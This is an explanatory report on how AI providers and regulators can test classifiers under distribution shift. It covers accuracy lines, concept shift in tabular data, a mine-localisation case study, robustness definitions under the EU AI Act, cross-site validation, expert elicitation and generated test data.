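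Both axes were scaled with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100% so that the points fall close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% among 162 models on the WILDS satellite images. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

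Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model in which two classes of input form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift moves the centres of the clouds closer together by a factor α, widens the clouds by a factor γ, and also moves them in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, and that knows nothing about that direction,

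Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before).

With α/γ = 0.7, the relation gives these figures:

| Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 points |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 points |

A regulator who knew this line could replace a requirement of 85% accuracy after the shift with one of about 93% on the ordinary test. Providers wouldn't need to collect shifted data for each product, and a shifted test would rank competing products in the same order as the ordinary one. But someone would first have to find the line by testing many models on the shifted data, and the regulator would also need some assurance that a new product lies on it.

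The WILDS tissue samples show how badly that assumption can fail. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance for this task, to 95% at the new hospital, so testing only at familiar hospitals would not have separated the useless models from the excellent ones. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue, which is the kind of change for which the FDA recommends testing at separate sites.

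The line can also fit poorly under a synthetic shift that seems harmless. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to every pixel of small photographs, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When they gave the noise the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs, the figure rose to 93%. A specification that names only "noise" could mean either kind. Miller and colleagues have no general rule for predicting which shifts will follow a line.

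### Models with unknown training data

These image results date from 2020 and 2021, so the size of the drops may not hold for current models. Developers now often start from a large model that someone else trained on data the developers can't inspect, which makes it harder even to define the ordinary test. Miller and colleagues faced this problem with models pretrained on other data. They counted only the data for the specific task as ordinary, whatever the model had seen before.

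The effect of pretraining varied by task. On the satellite images, pretrained models were more accurate but stayed on the same line as the others, while on the wildlife photographs they formed a separate line. Miller and colleagues suggest that the pretraining pictures show animals and objects from many viewpoints, which helps with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. On small everyday photographs, pretrained models with no training for the task deviated from the line and had smaller drops in accuracy.

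A current model may also have been trained on a public benchmark. A small drop in performance could then mean either that the model copes well with the shift or that it has already seen the shifted pictures. A provider that buys its model from another company usually can't tell which. It can reduce this uncertainty by collecting new test data from the conditions of use and comparing the model's performance across those conditions, for example on German and Austrian interviews recorded after the model's release.

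Large models don't necessarily follow the line either. The speech models that Ginjala and colleagues trained from different random seeds performed almost equally well on audiobooks but very differently on volunteer recordings. Large-scale pretraining therefore doesn't make the shifted test redundant.

### When the right answer changes

Most image benchmarks change the pictures and keep the labels, which is reasonable because people can usually label a picture from what it shows. A row in a table leaves out much more of the information that determines its label. A census record may list a person's age, education and occupation but not local wages, so the same record can go with a high income in California and a low one in Puerto Rico. P(y | x), the distribution of correct answers for a given input, differs between the two places because x omits local wages, which affect the answer.

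Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets of American census records, traffic accidents and taxi trips, and compares places and years. To separate the causes of a drop, they use a method that evaluates the model on a shared mix of inputs. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input before and after the shift, the shared frequency is proportional to

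p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The method compares answers on a shared input distribution, which gives high weight only to inputs that are common in both the old and new settings. It first moves from the old inputs to the shared ones, then replaces the old answers with the new ones, and finally moves to the new inputs. The change in error at the second step is due to a shift in P(y | x), and the changes at the first and third steps are due to a shift in P(x).

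An invented income model has a single input, whether someone works in an office or on a farm. In the old region 80% of people work in offices, and in the new one 20% do. The model's error rate is 10% for office workers and 20% for farm workers in the old region, and 20% and 30% in the new one. The shared mix is half office workers and half farm workers.

| Inputs | Answers | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
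| Old mix (80% office) | Old region | 12% | |
| Shared mix (50% office) | Old region | 15% | +3 points, from P(x) |
| Shared mix (50% office) | New region | 25% | +10 points, from P(y \| x) |
| New mix (20% office) | New region | 28% | +3 points, from P(x) |

The change in the answers therefore accounts for 10 of the 16 points. Without labelled data from the new region, the company might try to imitate the shift by giving each farm worker in its old data more weight and each office worker less. The expected error would then be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18%, but the true error is 28%.

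Reweighting by inputs cannot reproduce a change in P(y | x), however carefully the tester chooses the weights. It weights each old case by q(x)/p(x) so that the old mix of inputs matches the new one. Cases with the same x get the same weight, so the proportion of them with each answer stays the same. Weights that also depend on the answer can imitate label shift, as when flu becomes more common in winter, if the tester knows the new frequencies. To imitate a general change in P(y | x), the tester needs labelled cases from the new setting or a well-founded assumption about how the answers have changed.

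Some benchmarks split one dataset along a feature, as in *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning*. Because the split depends only on the inputs, the underlying P(y | x) is the same in both parts. However extreme the split, these benchmarks don't test how a model performs when the right answer for a given input has changed.

WhyShift, by Liu and colleagues, examined 169 pairs of an old and a new setting in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. It attributes most of the drop to changes in P(y | x) in 80% of the pairs according to its introduction, and in 87.2% according to its results. Five of its examples show how much the shifts vary. The table's last column gives the share of the variation in accuracy after the shift that a line fitted to the models' results explains.

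| Shift | Performance drop | Share of drop from P(y \| x) | Variation explained by a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 19% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 51% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 4% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 75% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 84% |

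The researchers created the last shift by changing the mix of ages within California. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy after the shift fairly well in the two examples where P(x) accounts for most of the drop, and poorly in the other three. However, the fit doesn't worsen steadily as the share in the third column rises.

Some popular tests did not reveal this problem. Liu and colleagues looked at five common datasets in which researchers train a model on the largest demographic group and test it on the smallest. The model usually did nearly as well on the smallest group as the best model trained on that group, which suggests that the relation between inputs and answers was much the same in both groups. A provider's model could therefore pass such a test and still fail in Puerto Rico.

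The finding rests on data from a few fields, and the count covers only pairs with a large drop. The count also includes any change in P(y | x), so some of it may be label shift rather than strict concept shift. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2025), a version of the same study, extends it to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in P(y | x) were still the most common, and training methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. Because largely the same team extended its own benchmark, this is weaker support than an independent replication.

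A company that screens loan or job applications needs some cases with known outcomes from the new setting. Liu and colleagues found that even a small set of such cases helps a good deal in choosing a model. Collecting them can be slow, since it may take years to learn whether a borrower repays.

### New phones, new people and later recordings

A provider can also build its test from changes it expects during the product's life. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that locates people underground, without satellite or radio signals. A smartphone records small distortions in the earth's magnetic field as its owner walks, and a neural network infers the location from them. The researchers trained networks on data from a historic silver mine in Germany, using 95 classes that mostly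 combined a location with a walking direction. They repeated most of the study in a former uranium mine.

The tests had four stages, each with more changes than the one before. The metric was precision, the share of the network's predictions of a given location that are correct, averaged over all locations. The table shows median precision in the silver mine for 112 configurations, each a choice of inputs and training settings.

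| Test data | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random part of the same recordings | 0.992 |
| A phone that supplied no training data | 0.797 |
| A new phone and a new person | 0.532 |
| A newer phone, the held-out person and recordings made 34 months later | 0.343, for the 42 classes still accessible |

The random test was also nearly useless for choosing between configurations. The researchers set aside 16 configurations that used only the strength of the magnetic field and never worked. Among the other 96, the rank correlation between the random test and the test with a new phone and person was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. The rank correlation between the two tests with new phones was 0.82.

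Part of the reason was an extra input, the angle at which the person held the phone. In the uranium mine, adding this angle to the three magnetic field components raised precision by 0.010 on the random test but lowered it by 0.202 on a new phone. A developer who relied on the random test would have kept the angle, although it was the input that did the most harm in use.

But the random test was unusually weak. The networks took overlapping stretches of recording as input, and at one common setting two neighbouring stretches shared 99.86% of their measurements. A random split puts one stretch in the training data and its near-copy in the test data, so the score partly reflects memorization. A developer who assigned each whole recording to either training or testing would have had a better ordinary test, and the gap between its score and those from the later stages might have been smaller.

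The comparison over time can mislead in a different way. For one set of inputs, precision over all 95 classes fell from 0.656 to 0.187, an apparent loss of 47 points. But because some passages had closed, the researchers could reach only 42 of the classes on their return, and the others counted as zero. Precision on those 42 was 0.422 (0.422 × 42/95 = 0.187), so about half the loss came from the closures. The remaining 23 points are an upper limit on the effect of changes in the magnetic field, because they also include the effects of the new phone and of uncertainty about where the old location markers had been.

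Platte and colleagues decide whether a configuration passes by training it repeatedly and checking the fifth percentile of the results, which 95% of the training runs exceed. They chose this over the average because of one configuration that collapsed in 34 of 77 runs. Its average precision was 0.325, far above the chance level of 1/95, but its fifth percentile was 0.0003, well below chance. A provider that trained it only once would have had a 44% risk of shipping a network that didn't work.

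Under the rule, the provider needs at least 59 runs for 95% confidence. The chance that all 59 exceed the true fifth percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the lowest result is a safe estimate of that percentile. For this small network, 59 runs take 22 hours on a graphics processor, but for a large language model they would require a prohibitive amount of computation. The rule also assesses a training procedure, but customers receive one trained network, which the provider can test directly if it already has the shifted data.

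The study included only two people per mine, and its last stage used two walks around the accessible loop, so it can't show how much performance varies between users. The pass mark is also easy to meet. Platte and colleagues require the fifth percentile of precision to exceed a multiple of chance, and they let whoever deploys the system choose the multiple. The configuration they proposed for the last stage reached 0.392, or 16.5 times chance, and passed at the stricter of the two levels they tried, ten times chance. With 42 classes, that level is a precision of 0.238, so a system whose predicted locations were wrong three times out of four could still pass.

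## What makes a shift realistic?

Platte and colleagues could test their location system on changes that had already happened, because they had the newer phone and the later recordings. A provider that tests before sale often has to argue about changes that haven't happened yet. People who call such a change realistic may mean different things, and each meaning leads to a different list of tests. They may mean that someone has observed one like it, that a provider could reasonably foresee it, that a known mechanism could produce it, that it stays close to the known data, or that the people affected think it matters.

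A hypothetical lender makes small, risky loans in an industrial region, where a quarter of the loans go unpaid. Its model predicts whether an applicant will repay. The lender plans to open in a coastal region that depends on tourism, and there may soon be a recession. Credit scoring is one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, as Teichmann (2026) notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, so a European lender would have to take these changes seriously.

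| Conditions | Share of applicants with seasonal jobs | Accuracy, permanent jobs | Accuracy, seasonal jobs | Overall accuracy | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, good times | 3% | 90% | 70% | 89.4% | |
| Home, recession | 3% | 85% | 55% | 84.1% | 5.3 points |
| Coast, good times | 30% | 90% | 70% | 84.0% | 5.4 points |
| Coast, recession | 30% | 85% | 55% | 76.0% | 13.4 points |

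### What a claim of robustness has to state

A model is only ever robust relative to something, as Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term. Their definition has four parts. The target is what must stay stable, here the model's accuracy. The modifier is what changes, here the applicants and whether they repay. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, which is not the same as a product's domain of use. The tolerance is the largest acceptable change in the target, and so works as a pass mark. With T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance, T is robust if

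d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m, and d measures how far the target then moves.

With a tolerance of 7 points, the lender's model is robust if D contains a recession at home and a move to the coast in good times, but not if D also contains a recession on the coast. The result depends on which shifts the lender includes, and Freiesleben and Grote leave that choice "up to the user". But they advise against including every conceivable shift, because any model does badly under some of them. They also suggest asking which changes might occur and which worst case calls for a guarantee.

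Every shift inside the domain has equal weight, however unlikely it is. Suppose the lender is certain to open on the coast and puts the chance of a recession at 10%. The expected drop is 0.9 × 5.4 + 0.1 × 13.4 = 6.2 points, which is within the tolerance, but the model still isn't robust because the 13.4-point drop in a recession exceeds it. Freiesleben and Grote think this all-or-nothing test is often more practical for judging a whole model, since probabilities for deployment conditions tend to be meaningless or unavailable. That seems too pessimistic about recessions, since economists regularly publish probabilities for them. Their argument is more convincing for a kind of loan that nobody has offered before. Likelihood still matters when the lender decides which shifts are too improbable to include in D.

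### Likelihood, severity and harm

People arguing about whether a shift is realistic often confuse three of its properties. Likelihood is the chance that the system will encounter the shift in use. Severity is how far the new data are from the old. Harm here means the drop in performance that the shift causes. The AI Act uses "severity" differently. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, so the word there refers to what happens to people.

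One common measure of how far apart two bodies of data are is the total variation distance. It is the smallest share of cases that one would have to replace to turn the old distribution into the new one, or

½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|,

summed over every kind of case z. The move to the coast raises the share of seasonal workers from 3% to 30%, so the distance is ½ × (0.27 + 0.27) = 0.27, and accuracy falls by 5.4 points. Suppose instead that 27% of applicants had moved from factory jobs to office jobs, and that the model judges both groups equally well. The distance would again be 0.27, but accuracy would not fall at all.

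A tiny change to an image can also badly degrade a model's performance. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a standard image network to sort kidney tumours into three subtypes, then altered the test images to mislead it. The AUC was 0.960 on unaltered images and fell to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429 at attack strengths of 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015, the last result being worse than guessing. A doctor shown altered images began to notice the noise only at a strength of about 0.19, more than a hundred times the strongest of these attacks. That threshold comes from one doctor and three image tiles, but the attacks would still be invisible even if it were off by a large amount.

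The harm a shift does also depends on the model. A vision transformer, a newer type of image network, started at almost the same AUC, 0.958, and fell only to 0.827 at the highest of the three strengths. A tester can measure a shift's severity from the data alone, but has to run the system to measure the harm.

These measurements do not show how often anyone would attack a pathology laboratory. So when a provider dismisses a test as "extreme", it helps to ask whether the provider means the shift is improbable, large or damaging. A recession on the coast would be damaging for the lender's model, but it is plausible.

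### Observed and foreseeable shifts

The most cautious position is that a test should contain only recorded shifts, because these are known to be possible. The lender could use its own loans from the last recession, and loans that another bank made on the coast. Such data usually include who repaid, so they capture changes in the right answer as well as in the mix of applicants.

But the lender may have records of a recession at home and of good times on the coast, and none of a recession on the coast. Its model would pass both available tests, with drops of 5.3 and 5.4 points, and then lose 13.4 points in use. Past data can also mislead. In 2020 unemployment in the United States rose sharply, yet the share of consumer loans with overdue payments fell, because the government sent households money and many lenders let them pause payments. A lender that had tested its model on loans from 2008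 to 2010 would have expected that share to rise.

Someone who favours recorded shifts can reply that the lender should look to other tourist regions that have been through recessions, since their banks have records. Those records would fill the gap on the coast, but they wouldn't have helped much with the payment pauses of 2020, which had no close precedent on that scale.

The lender bears part of the harm from any omission, through losses on bad loans. Seasonal workers bear the rest when the lender refuses them loans they would have repaid or grants them loans they can't repay. Wrongful refusals are hard to detect afterwards because the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

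The EU's AI Act requires providers to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks, whether or not anything similar has happened before. A lender that moves to a tourist region can easily foresee seasonal incomes. It can also foresee that a recession might occur during a five-year loan, even if it can't predict when. A nationwide payment pause would have been harder to foresee in 2019.

People differ in what they foresee. Three engineers in a start-up may not know that the hotels close in November, although any bank clerk on the coast could tell them. If the duty covered only what the provider actually foresaw, providers would benefit from knowing less. The natural solution is to ask what a competent provider in the same position should have foreseen, much as vehicle regulators compare an automated car with a careful human driver. Experts will still disagree about what a competent provider would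 have noticed.

This duty is hard to reconcile with the Act's recital about "unexpected situations", which a provider by definition hasn't foreseen. The lender can't write a separate test for each one, but it can check that its system refers unfamiliar applications to a person.

A provider that foresees a shift doesn't always have to eliminate the risk. Teichmann reads the Act through a principle from safety regulation, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a provider must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. On this reading, the lender might accept somewhat worse predictions in a deep recession if preventing them were ruinously expensive, and its borrowers would bear much of the remaining risk.

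### Shifts with a known mechanism

According to Freiesleben and Grote, one can describe any distribution shift as an intervention in the causal process that generates the data. They don't require such a description for a shift to count as realistic, but one could. The lender would then have to trace the chain of causes: tourists stay away, hotels cut working hours, incomes fall, and employees miss payments. A tester changes one step, such as the number of tourists, and works out how the later steps affect applicants and repayments.

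This lets the lender test a recession on the coast without any records of one. It could even have tested a payment pause before 2020, since a government can change the rules on repayment. Freiesleben and Grote also mention mechanisms that arise from the model itself. For example, applicants may make small transactions just to raise their credit scores. If more privileged groups learn to do this first, an initially fair model may begin to assign higher interest rates to everyone else. But the lender could reject a test in which unemployment triples and nobody's income changes, because no known mechanism would produce that.

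If every shift has some causal description, requiring one excludes nothing. The tester must also have evidence that the mechanism is real. Here the lender can look for that evidence in bank records. If the story about hotels is true, incomes should fall before payments stop, and hotel workers should miss more payments than teachers do.

Unknown mechanisms are a more serious problem. Before Zech and colleagues examined their pneumonia networks, few radiologists would have listed the markers at the edge of an X-ray as a reason a network might fail at another hospital. Testing on data from a new place can expose such a failure before anyone understands it, so a provider shouldn't reject an observed shift just because nobody can explain it. If the lender relies only on its causal story and has left out a factor such as fishing, the mistake will harm borrowers who fish for a living.

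### Shifts within a stated distance

A statistician might prefer to consider every distribution within a fixed distance of the known data, rather than guess which shifts will happen. If the total variation distance is at most 0.10, accuracy can't fall by more than 10 points, because replacing a tenth of the cases can change at most a tenth of the answers from right to wrong. This guarantee covers combinations of changes within that distance that nobody has thought of, which a list of named shifts can't do.

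The same limit allows impossible data. A tester could replace a tenth of the applicants with 19-year-olds who have worked full-time for 25 years. But the limit excludes the move to the coast, which the lender has already decided to make, because that shift has a distance of 0.27.

Ruling out impossible applicants and basing the limit on how much regions have differed in the past can fix both faults. These fixes require knowledge of mechanisms and of observed shifts, so the distance alone is not enough to choose realistic shifts. The wider limit also weakens the guarantee. At 0.27, accuracy could fall by as much as 27 points, about five times the drop on the coast in good times. A lender that had to prepare for such a drop might become so cautious that it refused many sound borrowers. But if the limit is too narrow, the lender will use the model on seasonal workers without having tested it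 on people like them.

The attacks on the kidney images follow this approach, and human eyesight limits how strong a realistic attack can be. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues consider much stronger attacks less relevant in practice because people could see the changes. Eyesight sets no such limit for a table of loan applicants, where a plausible row and a false one look much the same.

### Shifts that matter to the people affected

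At home, seasonal workers make up 3% of the lender's applicants. If the model's accuracy for them fell from 70% to 40%, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points. A lender that looks at the average would hardly notice a drop that would be obvious to the seasonal workers. This is the main argument for asking the people affected which shifts belong in a test. They may also know about changes that the lender doesn't, such as employers who have started to pay wages late.

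But different groups will want different tests. Seasonal workers may worry most about wrongful refusals, debt advisers about loans that people can't repay, and savers about many borrowers defaulting at once. The lender can partly address this by running all three tests, but if a change to the model reduces wrongful refusals and increases bad loans, someone has to decide which matters more. Groups that nobody consulted are likely to lose out from that decision.

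People may also fear a shift that can't occur, or never hear of one that will hurt them, such as a change in how a credit agency records missed payments. Their judgement is therefore better for prioritising possible shifts than for deciding which shifts are possible. But someone still has to judge how small a probability the lender may ignore, because no statistic can determine that. The Act gives no numerical limits for harms such as bias, and Teichmann similarly argues that weighing AI's benefits against risks to people's rights takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

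### Why two teams tested similar classifiers differently

Tamponi and colleagues compare a kidney-cancer classifier and a tuberculosis classifier that were tested under different kinds of shift. The kidney team used attacks within a stated distance of the original images, while the tuberculosis team used data that another hospital had already collected. Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference to the conditions of use. They consider deliberate manipulation a plausible risk in digital pathology, and they expect the tuberculosis classifier, which reads X-rays, to meet different populations. The original studies give other reasons for their choice of shifts.

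Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues chose attacks because cybersecurity matters in healthcare and very few studies had examined attacks on pathology systems. They don't estimate how often such an attack would happen. The AUC of 0.960 before any attack already came from a new site, Aachen.

Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul (2018), in *Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray*, started from a concern about deployment. They note that the World Health Organization had made no recommendation on software for detecting tuberculosis, partly because findings might not carry over to other settings. But they used the datasets available at the time. Their classifier's AUC was 0.850 on held-out images from Shenzhen and 0.705 on images from a research hospital in Maryland.

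The size of that drop is uncertain because the held-out set contained only about 66 images, which gives the 0.850 a margin of error of roughly 0.09. The definition of a positive case also changed, which adds to the uncertainty. The researchers call for studies in large screening programmes in places where tuberculosis is common, unlike Maryland.

Each threat also applies to the other system. The kidney classifier was trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of slides from more than 140 institutions. *Biased data, biased AI*, a study of 8,579 slides from that collection, found that the features of a network trained to classify cancers could be used to identify the institution that supplied a slide, with more than 86% accuracy. A pathology model could therefore rely on traces of the institution, as the pneumonia networks did. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning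 Systems* (2018), in turn, describes a motive for tampering with chest X-rays, because a positive result can justify procedures for which insurers pay more.

In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) chose two other shifts for chest X-rays. They tested eight models on smartphone photos of X-rays and on data from outside institutions, and found that some remained comparable to radiologists while others did not. Many studies don't report testing under any shift. *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* cites an earlier finding that 80% of published work on diagnosing tuberculosis from X-rays either used the same databases for training and testing or didn't comment on the test data.

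So the difference between the two studies seems to come mainly from the researchers' interests and the data they could get. The two systems may well face different threats in use, but neither study measured how often its threat occurs. Testers can instead start with where the system will be used. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand's *Test Report* (2025) describes testing a commercial tuberculosis screening product on chest X-rays from the Thai population. The testers needed images from this population because it included the intended patients.

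## How can test shifts be drawn from records, experts and simulation?

A provider that knows where customers will use its system still has to turn that knowledge into test data. It can set aside records from whole sites or periods, ask experts what might change, generate artificial cases, reproduce a change that has already affected a system in use, or let outsiders supply the tests.

### Holding out whole sites and periods

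A provider with labelled records from several sites can train the model on all sites but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every site. Medical statisticians call this internal–external cross-validation. It gives one score per site, and the provider can use the spread of these scores to forecast performance at a site that supplied no data. The same method works for records from different devices. When records are split by time period, the provider should train only on earlier records and test on later ones, because a model in use never has data from the future.

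Random cases from every site cannot replace cases from sites left out of training. In *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026), one model learned a separate adjustment for each hospital. The researchers could apply these adjustments to held-out stays from the same hospitals, but not to 626 stays in 20 other hospitals, because estimating a hospital's adjustment requires data from that hospital.

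Suppose a screening tool gets 90%, 88%, 85%, 84% and 83% of cases right at five held-out hospitals. If the sixth hospital comes from the same population of hospitals, there is a one-in-six chance that it will score below all of them. How far below is harder to estimate. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for the next score is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, k is the number of sites, and t is a multiplier that grows as k shrinks (2.78 for five sites, 2.09 for twenty).

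| Scores at the held-out hospitals | Mean | 95% range for the next hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 88, 85, 84, 83 | 86.0% | 77% to 95% |
| 90, 88, 85, 83, 70 | 83.2% | 59% to 107% |
| Twenty scores with the mean and spread of the first row | 86.0% | 80% to 92% |

One low-scoring hospital more than doubles the width of the range and pushes its upper end above 100%, which is an impossible score. Statisticians avoid such results by converting the scores to another scale before calculating the range.

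Some of the spread is also just chance. With 200 cases per hospital, sampling error alone gives each score a standard error of about 2.5 points, nearly as large as the standard deviation of 2.9 in the first row. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, a study protocol, separates the two with a random-effects model:

Y_k ~ Normal(μ_k, σ_k²), μ_k ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

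Here Y_k is the score observed at site k, μ_k is the true performance there, and σ_k² is the sampling variance. The forecast depends mainly on τ, the real variation between sites. The five scores in the first row are compatible with any τ from zero to about 8 points, so performance at the next hospital might be similar or much worse.

Forecasts of a model's performance can be narrow for one measure and wide for another. *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* reports an average C statistic, a measure much like the AUC, of 0.71 for a prognostic model, with a 95% range of 0.66 to 0.76 for a new population. Another measure of how well the same model separates patients varied widely. In *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction*, the AUC varied between hospitals no more than expected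 by chance, but the average gap between predicted and actual risk varied more, mostly because of one hospital with few patients. A provider should therefore forecast the metric used in its pass mark, even if another metric looks more stable.

Leaving out small sites makes estimates steadier but less informative about such sites. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications* held out only the seven of its eleven centres that had contributed at least 50 patients, and calculated ranges for performance in a new centre. More generally, the forecast fails if the next site differs in kind from the earlier ones, as when a lender whose branches are all in industrial towns opens one on the coast. A provider with some inputs from the new site can at least check for such a difference. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) held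 out five hospitals in turn and used a neural network to measure how far each new patient lay from the development data.

Testers can also use existing records to imitate some shifts that haven't happened. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) reweights held-out medical recordings so that only the association between diagnosis and recording source changes. It compares performance when the association is the same as in training, absent, and reversed. This method would have suited the pneumonia networks that learned to recognise the hospital, but it is imprecise when few images break the usual pattern. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test images show ill patients from hospital A or healthy ones from hospital B, and the other 100 show the reverse. To reverse the association, the tester has to give those 100 images 90% of the weight, which makes the result about as precise as one from 123 ordinary images. If no healthy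 patient came from hospital A, the method wouldn't work.

### Asking experts what could change

Before the lender has any records from the coast, it can ask people who know the region. A useful answer includes a variable, how far it could shift, what else would shift with it, and why.

Engineers can search for such changes systematically with methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is used in aviation and nuclear power and starts from the losses that people want to avoid. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to software with machine-learning components. Analysts list the hazards that could lead to each loss, turn each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy, and assign a controller, such as an automatic safeguard or a human supervisor, to enforce it. They also examine how the controller could cause harm, for example by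 suppressing a correct output.

For the lender, one loss is refusing a creditworthy borrower. The hazard is that the model gives low scores to people whose pay stops in winter. The constraint is that a winter gap alone must not lead to refusal, and the controller is a loan officer who reviews these cases. Two test shifts follow from this. In the first, more applicants have winter gaps. In the second, so many have them that the officer can't review every case. Testing the model alone would miss this overload.

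*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the method by tracing how each stage of a model's development handles data. This might show an analyst that the lender collected all its training data in summer. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts a method from the chemical industry, in which a group combines each variable with guide words such as "more", "less" or "late". Pairing "wages" with "late", for example, would lead the group to consider employers who delay payment.

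Hazard analysis produces a list of things that could go wrong, but no magnitudes. To get those, the lender can ask each expert separately for a low and a high value, show everyone the answers and the reasons, and let them revise. The record might look like this:

| Variable | Expected change on the coast | Moves together with | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with seasonal jobs | From 3% to between 20% and 40% | Number of tourists | Hotels are the main employers |
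| Hotel workers' winter income | 30% to 60% below summer | Share of seasonal jobs | Most hotels close in November |
| Applicants whose wages arrive late | From 1% to between 2% and 10% | Recession | Hotels delayed wages in the last bad season |

The third column matters because the variables can reach extreme values together. Suppose each variable has a 10% chance of exceeding its upper value. If they vary independently, the chance that all three do so is 0.1%, but if a collapse in tourism drives all of them, it could be close to 10%. Someone else can use the reasons to revise the ranges later, for instance when hotels start to open all year.

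Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The lender can check for this by asking the same experts about regions whose figures it already has and counting how often the true value falls within their ranges. This check does not cover variables that none of the experts thought of.

### Generating the shifted data

The lender now has a range but still needs cases. In a test set of 1,000 applicants from home, only 30 have seasonal jobs. Counting each of them more often would produce the right proportion, but the result would depend heavily on those 30 people. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose generating new cases instead. Write x_c for the variables that the tester shifts and x_r for all the others, normally including the correct answer. The shifted distribution is

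p_s(x_c) × p(x_r | x_c).

The tester chooses p_s, the new distribution of the shifted variables, and a generative model learns the other factor from the real test set. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the generator to produce the remaining variables for given values of x_c.
2. Choose a shift, such as raising the share of seasonal workers to 20%.
3. Draw values of x_c from the shifted distribution and let the generator fill in the rest of each case.
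4. Measure the model's performance on these cases.
5. Repeat with other magnitudes, such as 30% and 40%.

The output is a curve showing how performance changes with the size of the shift. The lender could use it to find the share of seasonal workers at which its model would fall below the pass mark.

To check the method on a real shift, van Breugel and colleagues trained models to predict deaths among American prostate cancer patients, then estimated how accurate the models would be on British patients. The generator learned from American data and the British distribution of a few variables. On average, the estimate differed from the accuracy on real British patients by 2.3 percentage points. Using the American test set unchanged gave an error of 25.8 points, and resampling it to match the British figures gave 18.0. Three methods given all the British inputs but not the outcomes were off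 by 20 to 25 points.

The experiment was easier than a real deployment in one respect, because the researchers removed any difference in death rates between the countries by selecting equal numbers of patients who died and who survived in each. The method also did poorly when it had the British distribution of only one variable, because the others then had to follow American patterns.

A similar test, from Covid patients in southern Brazil to those in the north, gave an average error of 4.5 points, compared with 22.6 for the unshifted data. But for a neural network the error was 17.8 points, while one of the methods that used northern inputs was off by only 3.3. A provider therefore can't assume that a low average error applies to its own model.

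A poor generator can make the estimate badly wrong. Van Breugel and colleagues compared three generators on an American income dataset with five racial groups. The best generator's estimates were within 3 points of the true accuracy for four groups but off by 17.6 points for the fifth, which made up 9% of the data. The second-best generator's estimates were off by 16 to 27 points in every group, although its data was only slightly further from the real data on a standard measure of distance (0.09 against 0.03). Training several generators and comparing their estimates gives some warning of such errors, but the estimates may be similar and still wrong if all the generators were trained on the same unrepresentative data.

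Even a perfect generator gives wrong accuracy estimates if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. This is concept shift, which van Breugel and colleagues leave out of scope. If the lender trained a generator on its records from good times and set the seasonal share to 30%, it would estimate the model's accuracy on the coast at 84%. In a recession the accuracy is actually 76%, and generating a million more applicants would make the lender more confident in its estimate without correcting it.

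Generated images may also not look like what a real device would produce. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* by comparing the effects of generated and real shifts. Their generator encodes a patient's X-ray, changes one attribute, such as the make of scanner, and decodes the image, largely preserving the anatomy. They ran pneumonia classifiers on the altered images and on real X-rays from the other scanner, matched by age and by how many patients had pneumonia.

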